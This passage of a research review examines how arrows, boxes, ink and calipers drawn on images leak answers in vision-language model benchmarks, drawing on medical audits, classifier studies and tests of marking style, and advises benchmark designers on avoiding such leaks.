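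A drawn mark is a different kind of leak from these two. If an arrow points to a hairline fracture, a text-only model receives neither the arrow nor the fracture and will probably answer incorrectly, so the question stays in the benchmark. To remove easy questions, Zhu and colleagues also dropped those that at least six of their VLMs answered correctly. This may have incidentally removed some questions that a mark had made easy.

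In *MEMLENS*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a stricter check to their benchmark of memory in long conversations with images. After filtering out questions that the text alone could answer, they gave models the relevant facts with and without the accompanying images. GPT-5.4's accuracy on 634 questions was 93.13% with the images and 1.74% without them. This drop is convincing evidence that the questions need images, but it doesn't show which part of an image supplies the answer. Accuracy would fall in the same way if every image had an arrow pointing to the answer, because removing the images would also remove the arrows.

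Withholding the question but keeping the image is more useful for finding marks. Suppose a photograph shows a menu, the question is "how much is the cheesecake?", and all four options are prices on the menu. Given the unmarked image and the options but no question, a model can only guess. If a red box surrounds the right price, the model can pick that price without knowing the question.

Wang and colleagues ran this image-plus-options test on their six medical question sets. Open models averaged 29.71% accuracy with only the options, 43.84% when the image was added, and 62.63% when the question was included too. The 14-point gain from the image may not come from marks, because an X-ray and a list of diagnoses often make the question obvious. To isolate the effect of marks, an auditor would have to run the test on marked and clean versions of the same images.

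Models can score higher when the question is left out. On the 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues selected to reduce shortcuts, models averaged 28.47% without the question text and 26.59% with it. In a sample of 300 wrong answers, a judging model attributed 32 partly to the question text overriding decisive evidence in the image. A high score with only the image and answer options is therefore a reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't prove that they leak the answer.

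### Training a simple model on the marks

Some shortcuts become visible only across many questions. To find them, Brown and colleagues split the test set into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and correct answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested every part. If training improves accuracy, the text of the questions must contain patterns that predict the answers.

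On CV-Bench, the text-only model's score rose by 13.1 points, from 47.3 to 60.3. It could have learned, for example, that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that included them. The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a benchmark about space in videos, and about zero on MMMU. Brown and colleagues also used a *random forest*, a simpler model that combines many decision trees, with hand-picked features such as an object's typical size. The random forest is less general, but it trains in seconds and shows which features matter most.

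A test that omits the image can't detect problems involving the image, so it could catch a pattern in the marks only if the text describes them. For instance, CV-Bench's depth questions name the colours of the boxes, so a text-only model could learn that the red box is usually right, but not that the thicker one is.

To detect leaking marks more generally, the simple model would need a description of the marks without the rest of the image. For each option, the description could include the colour, thickness and size of its box and whether an arrow points to it. If the model then predicted the answers to new questions better than chance, the marks would contain information about the answers. For marks that locate something in the image, the description would also need to cover their contents, such as whether the text inside a box matches one of the options.

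A person would still need to judge whether a positive result shows leakage. In depth questions, the larger box may often belong to the closer object because close objects look larger, which is a legitimate clue about depth. The method would also miss an isolated arrow that reveals one answer, since there would be no pattern to learn.

Training results can also mislead if questions about the same image end up in both the training and test parts, because the model may learn about that image instead of a general pattern. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about each scene together, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8. Results also vary between runs. Repeating the training with the text-only model gave gains on CV-Bench ranging from about 13 to 18 points, so a gain of a few points from a single run would be weak evidence of a leak.

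## Have leaking marks been found in published benchmarks?

Leaking marks have been found, but apparently only in medical benchmarks so far. In six medical question sets, Wang and colleagues found hundreds of questions whose images had an arrow, circle or similar mark pointing to the finding the question was about. However, erasing such marks lowered models' accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

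### Six medical question sets

Wang and colleagues published their audit in September 2026. It covers 7,706 multiple-choice questions:

| Question set | Source | Questions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | expert-level medical questions | 2,000 | 20% |
| MMMU-HM | health and medicine questions from MMMU | 1,712 | 26% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | a medical journal's quiz | 1,621 | 25% |
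| NEJM Image Challenge | a medical journal's quiz | 1,007 | 20% |
| MedThinkVQA | cases with several images | 720 | 20% |
| AMBOSS | a question bank for medical learners | 646 | 17% |

Several of these sources were made for teaching, which probably explains many of the marks. An arrow on a scan helps students learn what a tumour looks like.

The screening described earlier left 856 strong candidates for leaks, or 11% of all the questions if each candidate is a separate question. Most are locating marks, such as an arrow pointing at a tumour, which shows where the evidence is without naming the diagnosis.

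Rules for writing questions can lead to more marks that the question doesn't mention. *OpenMedReason* (2026), which describes questions for training medical VLMs, allows a question to mention arrows, circles or boxes only if it is about interpreting the marker. This stops the text of other questions from giving hints, but it also means they won't mention any arrow left in the image.

### How the marks came off

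Wang and colleagues took 370 of the 856 candidates and tried to erase the marks with AI tools, in four steps.

1. **Locate the mark.** A model received the image, the question and the correct answer, and gave the pixel coordinates of each mark. Its instructions were to box only the drawn strokes, so for a circle around a lesion it had to target the outline and spare the lesion. It also had to ignore panel letters, rulers, measuring calipers and medical devices.
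2. **Edit a masked crop.** An image-editing model received a crop of the area with a mask showing which pixels to replace. It made five versions from differently worded prompts. One prompt stressed leftover arrowheads and faint ghost lines, for example, and another stressed matching the surrounding colour and grain.
3. **Put it back.** The researchers pasted the result into the original image, but only inside the mask.
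4. **Check the result.** A judging model compared the original crop, the same crop with the target area in red, and the repaired crop. If no version was good enough, the editing model tried again, with a note about what had gone wrong.

This produced 200 usable image pairs. Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edits and judged 45 valid and one a minor concern. They agreed in all 46 cases that the original mark had probably or definitely offered a shortcut. Because the sample is small, the true share of valid edits could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

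The experiment had no control edits, so some of any drop in accuracy could come from the editing.

### A small drop in accuracy

Sixteen models answered each of the 200 questions ten times with the original image and ten times with the edited one. Averaging over all the models gives a drop of just over 1 point, or about two questions out of 200. Wang and colleagues report these results for individual models:

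| Model | Change in accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −3.75 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 |

The GPT results are consistent with arrows mainly helping models find the evidence. GPT-5.4 may find most of it without arrows, and GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest of the three, may not be able to use it even when an arrow points to it. GPT-5.4-mini would then benefit because it can use the evidence but doesn't always find it alone. But accuracy also fell by 3.20 points for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model, so this can't be the whole explanation.

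The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes, but their uncertainty can be roughly estimated from a similar experiment in which the same researchers reworded answer options in 306 questions. The intervals for single models in that experiment extended about 1.5 to 4 points either side of the estimate. With 200 questions and similar variability, they would extend about 2 to 5 points. The drops of more than 3 points may therefore be real, but the smaller ones could easily be chance. Even the average over all 16 models would be hard to distinguish from zero.

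The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller still. If 11% of the questions have such marks, and the marks raise accuracy on those questions by about 1.1 points, the overall score rises by about 0.1 points. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same calculation gives 0.4 points. These figures could be too low, because the test included only marks that were easy to erase.

One reason for the small effect is that the images themselves added little to accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests of open models on all six question sets, average accuracy was 62.63% with the image and 53.96% without it. If a whole image adds less than 9 points, an arrow on it is unlikely to add much. The models that Gurram and colleagues tested often kept reporting a lesion after an editing tool had erased it, so it is not surprising that answers also tend to stay the same when an arrow is removed.

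Marks may also be less useful in medical images than in everyday photographs, because finding an abnormality is only part of a diagnosis. *Your other Left! Vision-Language Models Fail to Identify Relative Positions* (2025) tested four VLMs on where organs and other structures lie relative to each other. All four did badly on plain images, and marking the structures improved their results only slightly.

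### Wording gave away more than arrows

Wang and colleagues also looked for clues in the answer options and edited the options to remove them. They tested these edits on 17 models, with 20 runs per question.

| Clue removed | Questions | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points | −7.60 to −5.59 |
| Only the correct option has a phrase about location, source or similar | 101 | −4.77 | −5.86 to −3.70 |
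| Wrong options have suspicious words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 | −5.18 to −1.79 |
| An arrow or other mark points to the finding | 200 | about −1.1 | not given |

For the length clue, GPT-5.4 rewrote one or two wrong options so that the correct one was no longer the longest. Models then chose the lengthened options 9.47 percentage points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. This suggests they had been using length as a clue, and that the edit didn't simply make the questions harder.

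The four rows come from different questions, so they don't show that a long option always helps more than an arrow. Rewriting a wrong option can also make it more plausible, which would exaggerate the drop. But length was also a more common clue than the strong image hints. The correct option was longer than every other option in 1,664 questions, about 22% of the total. For these six question sets, wording seems to be a bigger problem than image hints.

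### How often explanations used the marks

GPT-5.4 also read the models' explanations for the original images and judged whether they mentioned or relied on the mark. Wang and colleagues then counted cases of "bad use", where the explanation used the mark and the model answered correctly on the original image but incorrectly on the edited one.

| Model family | Models | Explanation used the mark | Bad use | Average change in accuracy |
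|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | 40.7% | 5.6% | −1.82 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 5 | 36.6% | 1.7% | −0.83 |
| MedGemma | 2 | 41.4% | 2.0% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 19.0% | 1.5% | −1.18 |

(The separate results for the three GPT models average −1.33, not −1.18, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.)

The models used the marks in their explanations far more often than erasing the marks turned a right answer into a wrong one. The MedGemma models used them in 41.4% of cases, yet their average accuracy rose slightly after the marks were erased. A model may write that an arrow points to a fracture only because it is describing the image, and it might have found the fracture without the arrow.

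Even the bad-use figures probably overstate the harm, because they include only changes from right to wrong. In 5.6% of the Qwen3.5 models' answer pairs, the explanation used the mark and the answer changed from right to wrong when the mark was removed. Accuracy fell by only 1.82 points, so at least 3.8% of the answers must have changed from wrong to right. Some of the changes in both directions were presumably random.

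These explanations mentioned marks much more often than those in Rahimiakbar and colleagues' tests with photographs. This may be because published descriptions of scans often refer to arrows, so pointing one out sounds natural in a medical explanation. Also, Wang and colleagues looked at all the explanations, while the count for photographs covered only answers that had followed a misleading mark.

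### Answers written on the image

Text on an image can leak an answer much more directly than an arrow can, but the screening flagged revealing text in only 65 questions, fewer than 1% of the total. Three of Wang and colleagues' examples show that such leaks can have very different results.

One MMMU-HM question is about a foreign object in an X-ray of the abdomen. The correct answer is a filter in the inferior vena cava, a large vein, and the image includes the word "OPTEASE", a brand of such filters. A model that has learned to associate the brand with these filters can answer without recognizing the object. The tested model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, but this doesn't show that the brand name was responsible, because removing the image also removed the filter.

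The evidence is better for a MedThinkVQA question about a patient with heart disease. One of its images is a table that contains the exact words of the correct option, "Dystrophic calcification", and no other option in full. The model answered correctly and cited the table. It also answered correctly when given only the images and options, but chose a different option when it had no images.

In another MedThinkVQA case, the label "left fallopian tube" names the organ in the correct diagnosis, a twisted left fallopian tube. Given only the images and options, the model mentioned the label but chose a diagnosis involving both the tube and the ovary. So a model can use leaked text in its reasoning and still get the answer wrong.

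Only 15 of the 65 questions were suitable for direct editing, and 14 of those edits passed automated checks. In many of the other questions, the text was part of the task, or removing it would have spoiled the image. Wang and colleagues did not fully compare accuracy before and after these repairs, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

Annotations can also leak through a caption. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) examines medical datasets in which a model has to outline a lesion and receives a caption based on the annotations. In the training images of Kvasir-SEG, a collection of polyp images, the caption alone predicted 77% of the variation in lesion size. The caption therefore gives the model information about the outline that it would otherwise have to get from the image.

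### The 1,000 questions that remained

Wang and colleagues used their audit to build a smaller benchmark, also called MedQA-MM. They started with the 4,432 questions in MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-HM and kept 1,000 that they considered difficult and dependent on the image. They filtered out or repaired questions with shortcuts and removed cases in which a visible medical device revealed the answer.

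Models averaged 5.21% on these questions when they received the text and options but no image, and 12.33% when they received only the options. Both figures are well below chance, which is 20% to 26% for the three sources.

The likely reason is how the researchers selected the questions. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions without seeing the images and gets 250 right. If a benchmark's creators drop those 250 because the model "solved" them without the image, its recorded accuracy on the remaining 750 is zero. Milder filters also lower accuracy, but by less. *Kairos* (2026), a video benchmark, drops a question if at least three of five text-only models get it right. Even if all five were guessing among four options, this would lower their average accuracy on the remaining questions from 25% to about 21%.

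If the models guessed afresh, though, their accuracy would return to the chance level. The figure of 5.21% is probably so low either because it comes partly from the same answers that the researchers used to choose the questions, or because the text consistently leads models to the same wrong options. In the second case, the text still contains information, but it points away from the answer. Models that weren't used to choose the questions might well score higher without the image.

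The average of 26.59% with the full input is also hard to interpret. The researchers deliberately chose questions that models found difficult, so the low score doesn't show that models can barely read medical images. Selecting questions this way also tends to keep faulty ones, because sensible answers to them are often marked wrong. Medical experts examined a separate sample of 70 errors and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or data, more than to any other cause.

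Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free". They link to a dataset page on Hugging Face, but say that licences, image rights and individual questions must be fully checked before any public release. The images with erased marks need further review by clinicians.

### Ink and calipers in older medical models

Researchers knew about leaking marks in medical images years before anyone tested VLMs on multiple-choice questions. Most models then were image classifiers, which learn to sort one kind of image into fixed categories, such as melanoma and harmless mole.

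Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with violet surgical ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested whether this ink affected a classifier with European approval as a medical device (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019). They photographed 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles with and without ink. They also cropped the pictures to remove the markings.

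| Images | Melanomas correctly detected | Harmless moles correctly cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% |

The ink caused about 41 additional false alarms among the 107 moles. The confidence intervals for specificity, 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it, do not overlap. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned to associate ink with cancer because ink was more common on melanomas in the training images.

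The ink was on the skin when the picture was taken, so it isn't strictly a mark in the sense used for arrows and boxes, but it still pushes the classifier towards "melanoma". In a test set with ink only on the melanomas, this classifier would have detected 100% of them while correctly identifying 84.1% of the moles as benign, and nobody would have noticed a problem. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* reports rulers, coloured circle markers and signs drawn by doctors in the public ISIC archive, which many skin cancer studies use.

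Fetal ultrasound images have a similar problem. To estimate a baby's weight, a clinician finds standard views of the head, abdomen and thigh bone, then adds text and calipers, which are small markers at the start and end of each measurement. The arrangement of the calipers reveals which view the image shows. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 2,830 images with these marks to recognize the views. It got 97.0% right on new images with marks and 85.6% on images without them.

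Part of that gap may come from image quality, because clinicians put calipers on their best images. A fairer comparison tests both classifiers on the same unmarked images. When Mikolaj and colleagues erased the marks from the training images, accuracy on the unmarked test images rose from 85.6% to as much as 93.8%. So the original classifier had probably relied on the marks instead of learning enough about the anatomy. Erasing the marks made no clear difference on images from another country, where accuracy stayed at about 80%.

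In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) found an effect even when the task was to outline structures, for which calipers seem much less useful. They tested one model on the same images with and without marks. Without the marks, its overlap with the correct outlines, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 76.97 to 70.85 for the head and from 93.82 to 91.84 for the thigh bone.

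The study also used 110 videos in which a clinician froze the picture and then added text and calipers. The model's outlines changed as the marks appeared, although the anatomy stayed the same. This is unusually good evidence because nobody had to erase anything, so there were no editing traces to confuse the model. A model trained on cleaned images gave much more stable outlines.

A classifier can also pick up information without using it. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (December 2025) tested this in ultrasound classifiers, using scanner type and other background information. A classifier's internal features contained enough information to identify the scanner fairly well, but the directions in those features that identified the scanner were nearly unrelated to the directions the classifier used to recognize a view. This suggests that it was not using the scanner information. When the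 researchers altered the training data so that most images of each view came from one scanner, the two sets of directions overlapped more. Nobody seems to have applied this method to calipers yet.

These classifiers learn what ink or a caliper is associated with only from their training images. If ink is equally common on moles and melanomas in those images, a classifier has no basis for associating ink with cancer. A VLM, by contrast, may already have learned that an arrow means "look here", so it can use an arrow in a benchmark it has never trained on. The classifier results therefore show that marks in medical images can mislead a model badly, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much arrows affect a VLM's benchmark accuracy.

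### Little evidence outside medicine

There seem to be no published reports of leaking drawn marks in named benchmarks of documents, screenshots, satellite images or video. The same may be true of charts. The lack of reports is weak evidence that these benchmarks are free of them, since most audits are designed to find other problems and use methods that would miss a mark.

*MMGist* (2026) tested five models on questions from widely used benchmarks without the images, collecting eight answers per model. It traced the questions that models could still answer to hints in the text and to general knowledge, but a test without images can't detect marks drawn on them.

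The closest result for video concerns subtitles. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos. The model got 61.56% of the questions with available subtitles right when given only the transcript and the question. It got 30.56% of the other questions right from the question alone. The transcript was a separate text input, but subtitles shown in the video frames could supply the same information.

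For satellite images, the nearest evidence comes from Chua and colleagues, who added boxes to help models count aircraft. The boxes also improved how well the models' descriptions matched the images, by 6.17% on average as measured by an automatic score. But because the researchers added the boxes themselves, this isn't an example of a benchmark leaking its answers.

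## How can benchmark designers keep marks from giving the answer away?

The simplest way is to leave marks out of the image whenever the question makes sense without them. When a question does need marks, designers can put the same kind of mark on every candidate, so that the marks show what the question is about but not which answer is right. The style of the marks also matters, because even changing circles to squares can reorder a leaderboard.

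### Boxes in the answer file

Designers often need to know where the evidence is, for example to check a question or to sort questions by object size. They can store the location as coordinates next to the correct answer, without drawing anything on the image. *Look Before You Reason* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in COCO-ObjQA, a benchmark of 8,537 multiple-choice questions about objects in everyday photographs. Each record includes a box around the object, but in a standard test the model receives only the full image, the question and the options. The paper's figures show the boxes, with captions stating that they aren't part of the input.

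Gemini 3 used the boxes to write the questions. It received the full photograph, a crop of one object, the object's category and its box. It was told to ask about something visible on the object without mentioning the crop, the box or the object's location. A question that mentions the location, such as "what colour is the cup at the bottom left?", would reveal where the object is, just as a box drawn on the picture would.

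A detail that is clear in a crop may be hard to see in the full image, so GPT-5.4 then checked whether the full image was enough to answer each question and whether the recorded answer was correct. Chen and colleagues also inspected the 319 riskiest questions by hand. Of these, 94.7% were answerable and 90.6% had a correct recorded answer. They removed the confirmed failures.

Without a box, the words have to identify the object. The researchers therefore used only objects whose category appears once in the photograph. This rule excludes many crowded scenes, and Chen and colleagues say the benchmark isn't a comprehensive test of how objects relate to each other.

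When the boxes are left off the images, the scores also measure how well models find the object, and designers can still use the stored boxes to see where models struggle. Qwen3-VL-8B got 93.1% of the questions right when the object's box took up more than a tenth of the image, but 79.2% when it took up 1% or less. Drawing the boxes on the images would probably have hidden part of that difference.

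Designers can also use stored boxes to grade how well a model finds the relevant region, separately from its answer. Chen and colleagues had models write the region's coordinates before answering. They measured the overlap with the true box as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Their trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the average overlap from 0.24 to 0.43 and accuracy from 86.9% to 91.6%. If the boxes had been drawn on the images, a model could have copied the coordinates from them.

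The true boxes influenced the answers in only one experiment, which the paper labels as a separate test. While the model writes its answer, the researchers' system normally strengthens the stored information about the image region that the model has chosen. In the separate test, they replaced that region with the true box, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points on three benchmarks. The images still had no marks on them, but the model got help that it wouldn't have with a new photograph, so it makes sense to keep these results apart from the main scores.

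Keeping the boxes in the answer file works only if the testing program doesn't send them to the model by mistake. In their appendix's list of possible shortcuts, Wang and colleagues recommend setting a strict list of the fields a model may receive and removing filenames and other hidden data. A filename such as "wrist_fracture.png" can give away the answer even when the image has no arrow.

### Delete, erase or report separately?

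It is harder to deal with images that already have marks. If the unmarked original still exists, designers should use it. Otherwise they can delete the question, erase the mark, or keep the mark and report an *annotation-aided score*, which is a score obtained with marks on the image and reported as such. Wang and colleagues recommend different treatments for different marks:

| What is on the image | Recommended treatment |
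|---|---|
| Arrow | Erase it if pointing out the region isn't part of the task, then check the medical content |
| Circle or box | Erase it and retest; delete the question if erasing damages the image |
| Highlight or coloured overlay | Treat the question as annotation-aided |
| Measuring calipers | Erase them if the model shouldn't know the size; otherwise state the size in the question |
| Brightness or contrast edit that makes the target stand out | Compare with the original if possible, and flag the risk |
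| Tight crop centred on the lesion | Show a wider view, or label the location as provided |
| Traces of an earlier repair | Have an expert check the image; delete the question if the repair added errors |

Highlights probably get separate treatment because they cover a whole area. An erasing tool can often fill in the thin line of a circle from the pixels on either side, but it would have to invent most of what lies under a solid patch. The advice on calipers is also useful outside medicine. If a question needs information that a mark provides, the designer can put it in the text, where everyone can see that the model has it.

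Deleting questions adds no new errors to the images, and the loss of precision can be small. If Wang and colleagues had deleted all 856 strong candidates for leaks from their 7,706 questions, confidence intervals would have become only about 6% wider. The bigger problem is that the remaining questions might have more obvious findings than the original set, because people tend to draw arrows at things that are hard to find. Good medical questions are also scarce, and Wang and colleagues warn against deleting a question just because it is on their list.

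Erasing marks keeps more of the questions. About 54% of the images the researchers tried to repair passed their checks. If the same share of all 856 passed, about 5% of the questions would be lost instead of 11%. But an expert has to check each repaired image, and erasing can leave traces that people can't see but that still influence a model, as Gurram and colleagues found with erased lesions. Since erasing marks in the medical sets lowered accuracy by only about one point on average, careless editing could easily do more harm than the marks.

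An annotation-aided score requires no image editing and keeps every question, but it must be reported separately from the score on clean images. Suppose a benchmark has 890 questions with clean images and 110 with arrows that nobody can safely erase. A model gets 60% of the first group right and 80% of the second. The combined score, 62.2%, is less informative than the two separate scores because it mixes unaided search with reading marked images.

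The 20-point difference still wouldn't measure how much the arrows help, because the two groups contain different questions. Drawing marks on some of the clean images, as Shen and colleagues did with ZoomGainBench, would let designers compare accuracy on the same questions with and without marks.

All three approaches sacrifice some realism. But erasing an arrow that a teacher added after the diagnosis makes the image more like the ones in daily practice, because the radiologist first read the scan without it. Calipers, however, may well appear on a real ultrasound image, since clinicians measure things while they work. For most benchmarks of unaided search, it is sensible to look for the original image first. If it can't be found, designers can erase the mark, provided the repair passes expert review, and otherwise report the question as annotation-aided. Deleting the question makes sense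 when the mark gives away the answer itself and nobody can remove it cleanly.

### Marking every candidate alike

When a question needs marks, the aim is to keep them from favouring an answer. BLINK's depth questions do this by putting the same kind of circle on both points.

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, used another form of equal marking. Their benchmark, R-Bench, tests whether models report nonexistent relationships between objects in an image. One part has 3,768 yes-or-no questions about pairs of marked objects. A typical question would be whether there is a man in the red box riding a bike in the green box. Both objects have a mark whether the answer is "yes" or "no", so the marks identify the man and the bike without revealing whether he is riding it.

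People checked the questions by hand and removed those in which the mark was on a different object from the one in the text. The correct answer was "yes" for 2,896 questions and "no" for 872, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got 77% right. To avoid rewarding this, Wu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five random subsets with equal numbers of each answer. The models they tested, all now old, got 52% to 60% on these subsets, where guessing gives 50%.

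A score near chance could simply mean that the models couldn't read the marks. To test for this, the researchers first drew one box or filled area per question, in red or green at random, and asked what the object in it was. The models named 71% to 83% of the objects correctly. The true figures are probably higher, because the scoring rejected some synonyms, such as "bike" for "bicycle". So the models could usually tell which object was marked, and their trouble with the main questions was mostly about relationships. Other designers could usefully copy this check.

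Only the preliminary check used random colours. In R-Bench itself, red always marks the subject of the relationship and green the object. This doesn't leak the answer, because the answer is always "yes" or "no". However, a model that reads green boxes badly would appear to have trouble specifically with the objects of relationships.

Colours matter more when they stand for the options, as in "which is closer to the camera, the object in the red box or the one in the blue box?" If the right answer is red in 60% of the questions, a model that always picks red gets 60% without looking at anything else. Choosing the colours at random helps, but in a set of 100 questions, chance could still put red on the right answer from about 40 to 60 times. Designers can instead assign the colours so that red is right exactly 50 times. Better still, they can ask every question twice with the colours swapped,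 so a model that always picks red gets only one of each pair right.

The same goes for line thickness, label letters and the side of the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues balanced the letters and sides in their 100 depth questions, so they could attribute the remaining effects to their cues.

Identical marks can still differ in visibility. A red circle stands out less on a red car than on a green hedge. Xu and colleagues included marks whose colour a program had chosen to contrast with the background. For 14 of the 28 models in their application tests, the best-perceived style used such a colour. But choosing colours this way makes a mark's colour depend on what is under it, which is a new problem. For a question with two candidates, a designer could avoid this by giving both marks a white line with a black edge, which should be visible on almost any background.

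### Questions about a mark that isn't there

A model can also do well on questions with marks while ignoring the marks. If it is asked what the red arrow points to in a picture of a dog on a lawn, it might answer "a dog" because the dog is the most obvious thing in the picture. If designers usually point arrows at prominent objects, a model that answers this way will seem to be good at reading arrows.

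Xu and colleagues included control questions in VP-Bench to catch such habits. In 4.5% of the items (about 1,750 of 38,932), the image lacks the mark that the question mentions. The paper also gives a rate of one control per six entries in the benchmark's first stage, which doesn't match that share. Another 8% of the items are labeled "Incorrect Model VP Instruction" ("VP" stands for visual prompt). In these questions, apparently, every option that describes something is wrong, so the model has to reject them all.

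Control questions are easy to make when a program draws the marks, since the designer only has to leave out the drawing step. Designers should report accuracy on these questions separately. If 4.5% of the questions are controls, a model that fails all of them loses only 4.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, which is easy to miss. The controls also need enough variety in their wording and options. If "there is no arrow" appears as an option only when there is no arrow, a model can distinguish the controls from the other questions by their text.

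These questions test whether a model uses the mark, which is almost the opposite of testing for a leak. A model that always follows arrows would do well on the ordinary questions and could correctly report a missing arrow, but it would still pick the wrong answer if an arrow pointed to it. To find leaks, designers need the tests that remove or move the mark.

### When a different style changes the ranking

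Even marks that favour no option can distort a score. Feng and colleagues reported in December 2025 that changing the style of the marks moved some models' accuracy by up to 21 percentage points on the same images and questions.

Feng, Lian and colleagues began by looking at BLINK, whose marks weren't consistent. In *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, a blog post about the study, they describe finding both red and white marks, with labels sometimes above the circle and sometimes to its right. A person would hardly notice these differences. To see whether they affected models, the researchers tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and five open ones (InternVL3-8B, Gemma 3-4B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B).

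The models did BLINK's relative depth task and its semantic correspondence task, in which they match a marked point, such as the tip of a wing, across two images. BLINK has only 224 questions for these tasks, so the researchers built VPBench from two larger datasets. VPBench has 35,088 marked images, or 2,193 for each of 16 marking styles. The usual style is a small red circle with a label above it. The others change the colour, shape or size of the mark, or the position, size or wording of the label.

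On the depth task, changing the size of the mark or the position of its label generally mattered more than changing its colour or shape. On the correspondence task, changes to the label had the biggest effects. With smaller label text, the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B fell by more than 10 points, and Llama 4 Scout dropped from third place to sixth. On the depth task, Llama 4 Scout did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red marks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with blue marks. No style was best or worst for every model.

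Feng and colleagues then showed how someone could use this to favour or harm a particular model. They chose InternVL3-8B and the depth questions from BLINK. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Usual style | Square marks | Larger labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.41% (1st) | 90.59% (1st) | 85.88% (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.65% (2nd) | 76.47% (5th) | 81.18% (2nd) |
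| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.65% (2nd) | 84.71% (2nd) | 76.47% (5th) |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.47% (4th) | 63.53% (8th) | 77.65% (3rd) |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.29% (6th) | 77.65% (3rd) | 71.76% (7th) |

The scores fit a test of 85 questions, so some of these changes look less impressive. With larger labels, InternVL3-8B overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by getting one more question right while Gemini 2.5 Pro got one fewer. The drop with square marks was larger, at 11 questions. But the researchers were looking for a style that would hurt this model, and the worst of 16 results will usually look bad partly by chance.

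VP-Bench provides some independent support. Xu and colleagues tested models on tasks such as medical images and screenshots, once with the style that each model perceived best and once with a style chosen at random from those that were best for some model. With its best style, GPT-4o did about 6 points better on medical images but 11 points worse on street scenes. DeepSeek-VL2 fell from 86.93% to 67.50% on screenshots. But the average change across all models was less than 2 points on every task. The choice of style can therefore change one model's score a lot while barely changing the average, and giving each model the style it perceives best isn't a reliable way to make a comparison fair.

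All nine models that Feng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be less sensitive to such details, so designers should measure the effect again rather than assume it is still 21 points.

### Is it the style or the sample?

Small tests give unstable rankings even if the marks never change. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from VPBench and found that the order of the models changed substantially between sets. This isn't surprising, because at 75% accuracy on 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way.

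To separate the effect of style from this kind of luck, they used a *paired bootstrap*. It works like this:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy on these questions with the usual style and with a different one.
3. Subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this many times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

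If the range doesn't include zero, the style probably affects accuracy. Both accuracies come from the same questions, as in McNemar's test, so the effect of drawing unusually easy questions mostly cancels out.

Every model had a significant difference for at least one style, but this is weak evidence for any one model. If the styles made no difference and the 16 comparisons were independent, a model would still have a 56% chance of at least one significant result. All nine models are much less likely to have one by chance, and drops of more than 10 points on a test as large as VPBench are even better evidence.

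Feng and colleagues also define a ratio, R, to compare the two sources of variation. For each alternative style, they take the variance of the difference in accuracy over the random draws. They average this over the styles and divide by the variance of the accuracy with the usual style:

R = average variance of the difference between styles / variance of accuracy with the usual style

They take an R of 1 or more to mean that a change of style disturbs accuracy at least as much as a new sample of questions would. But the numerator depends mainly on how many individual answers change, not on how far the score moves. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right with red circles. With blue circles, 10 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong ones become right. The score is still 75%, yet R is about 1.07. With squares, 10 right answers become wrong and nothing else changes. The score falls to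 65%, but R is only about 0.48.

A high R therefore shows that a model's answers are unstable, but some of that instability may be random. The differences in accuracy and their confidence intervals are more useful than R for finding out whether the style favours some models over others.

Changes that people can barely see also affected the results. The team noticed this by accident, when members got different results from what should have been the same test. One cause was JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. Four compression settings that look nearly the same to people produced noticeably different model rankings on BLINK's depth questions. On MME, an older benchmark without such marks, only one pair of models changed places. According to the blog post by Feng and colleagues, compression changed the rankings much less when the test was larger.

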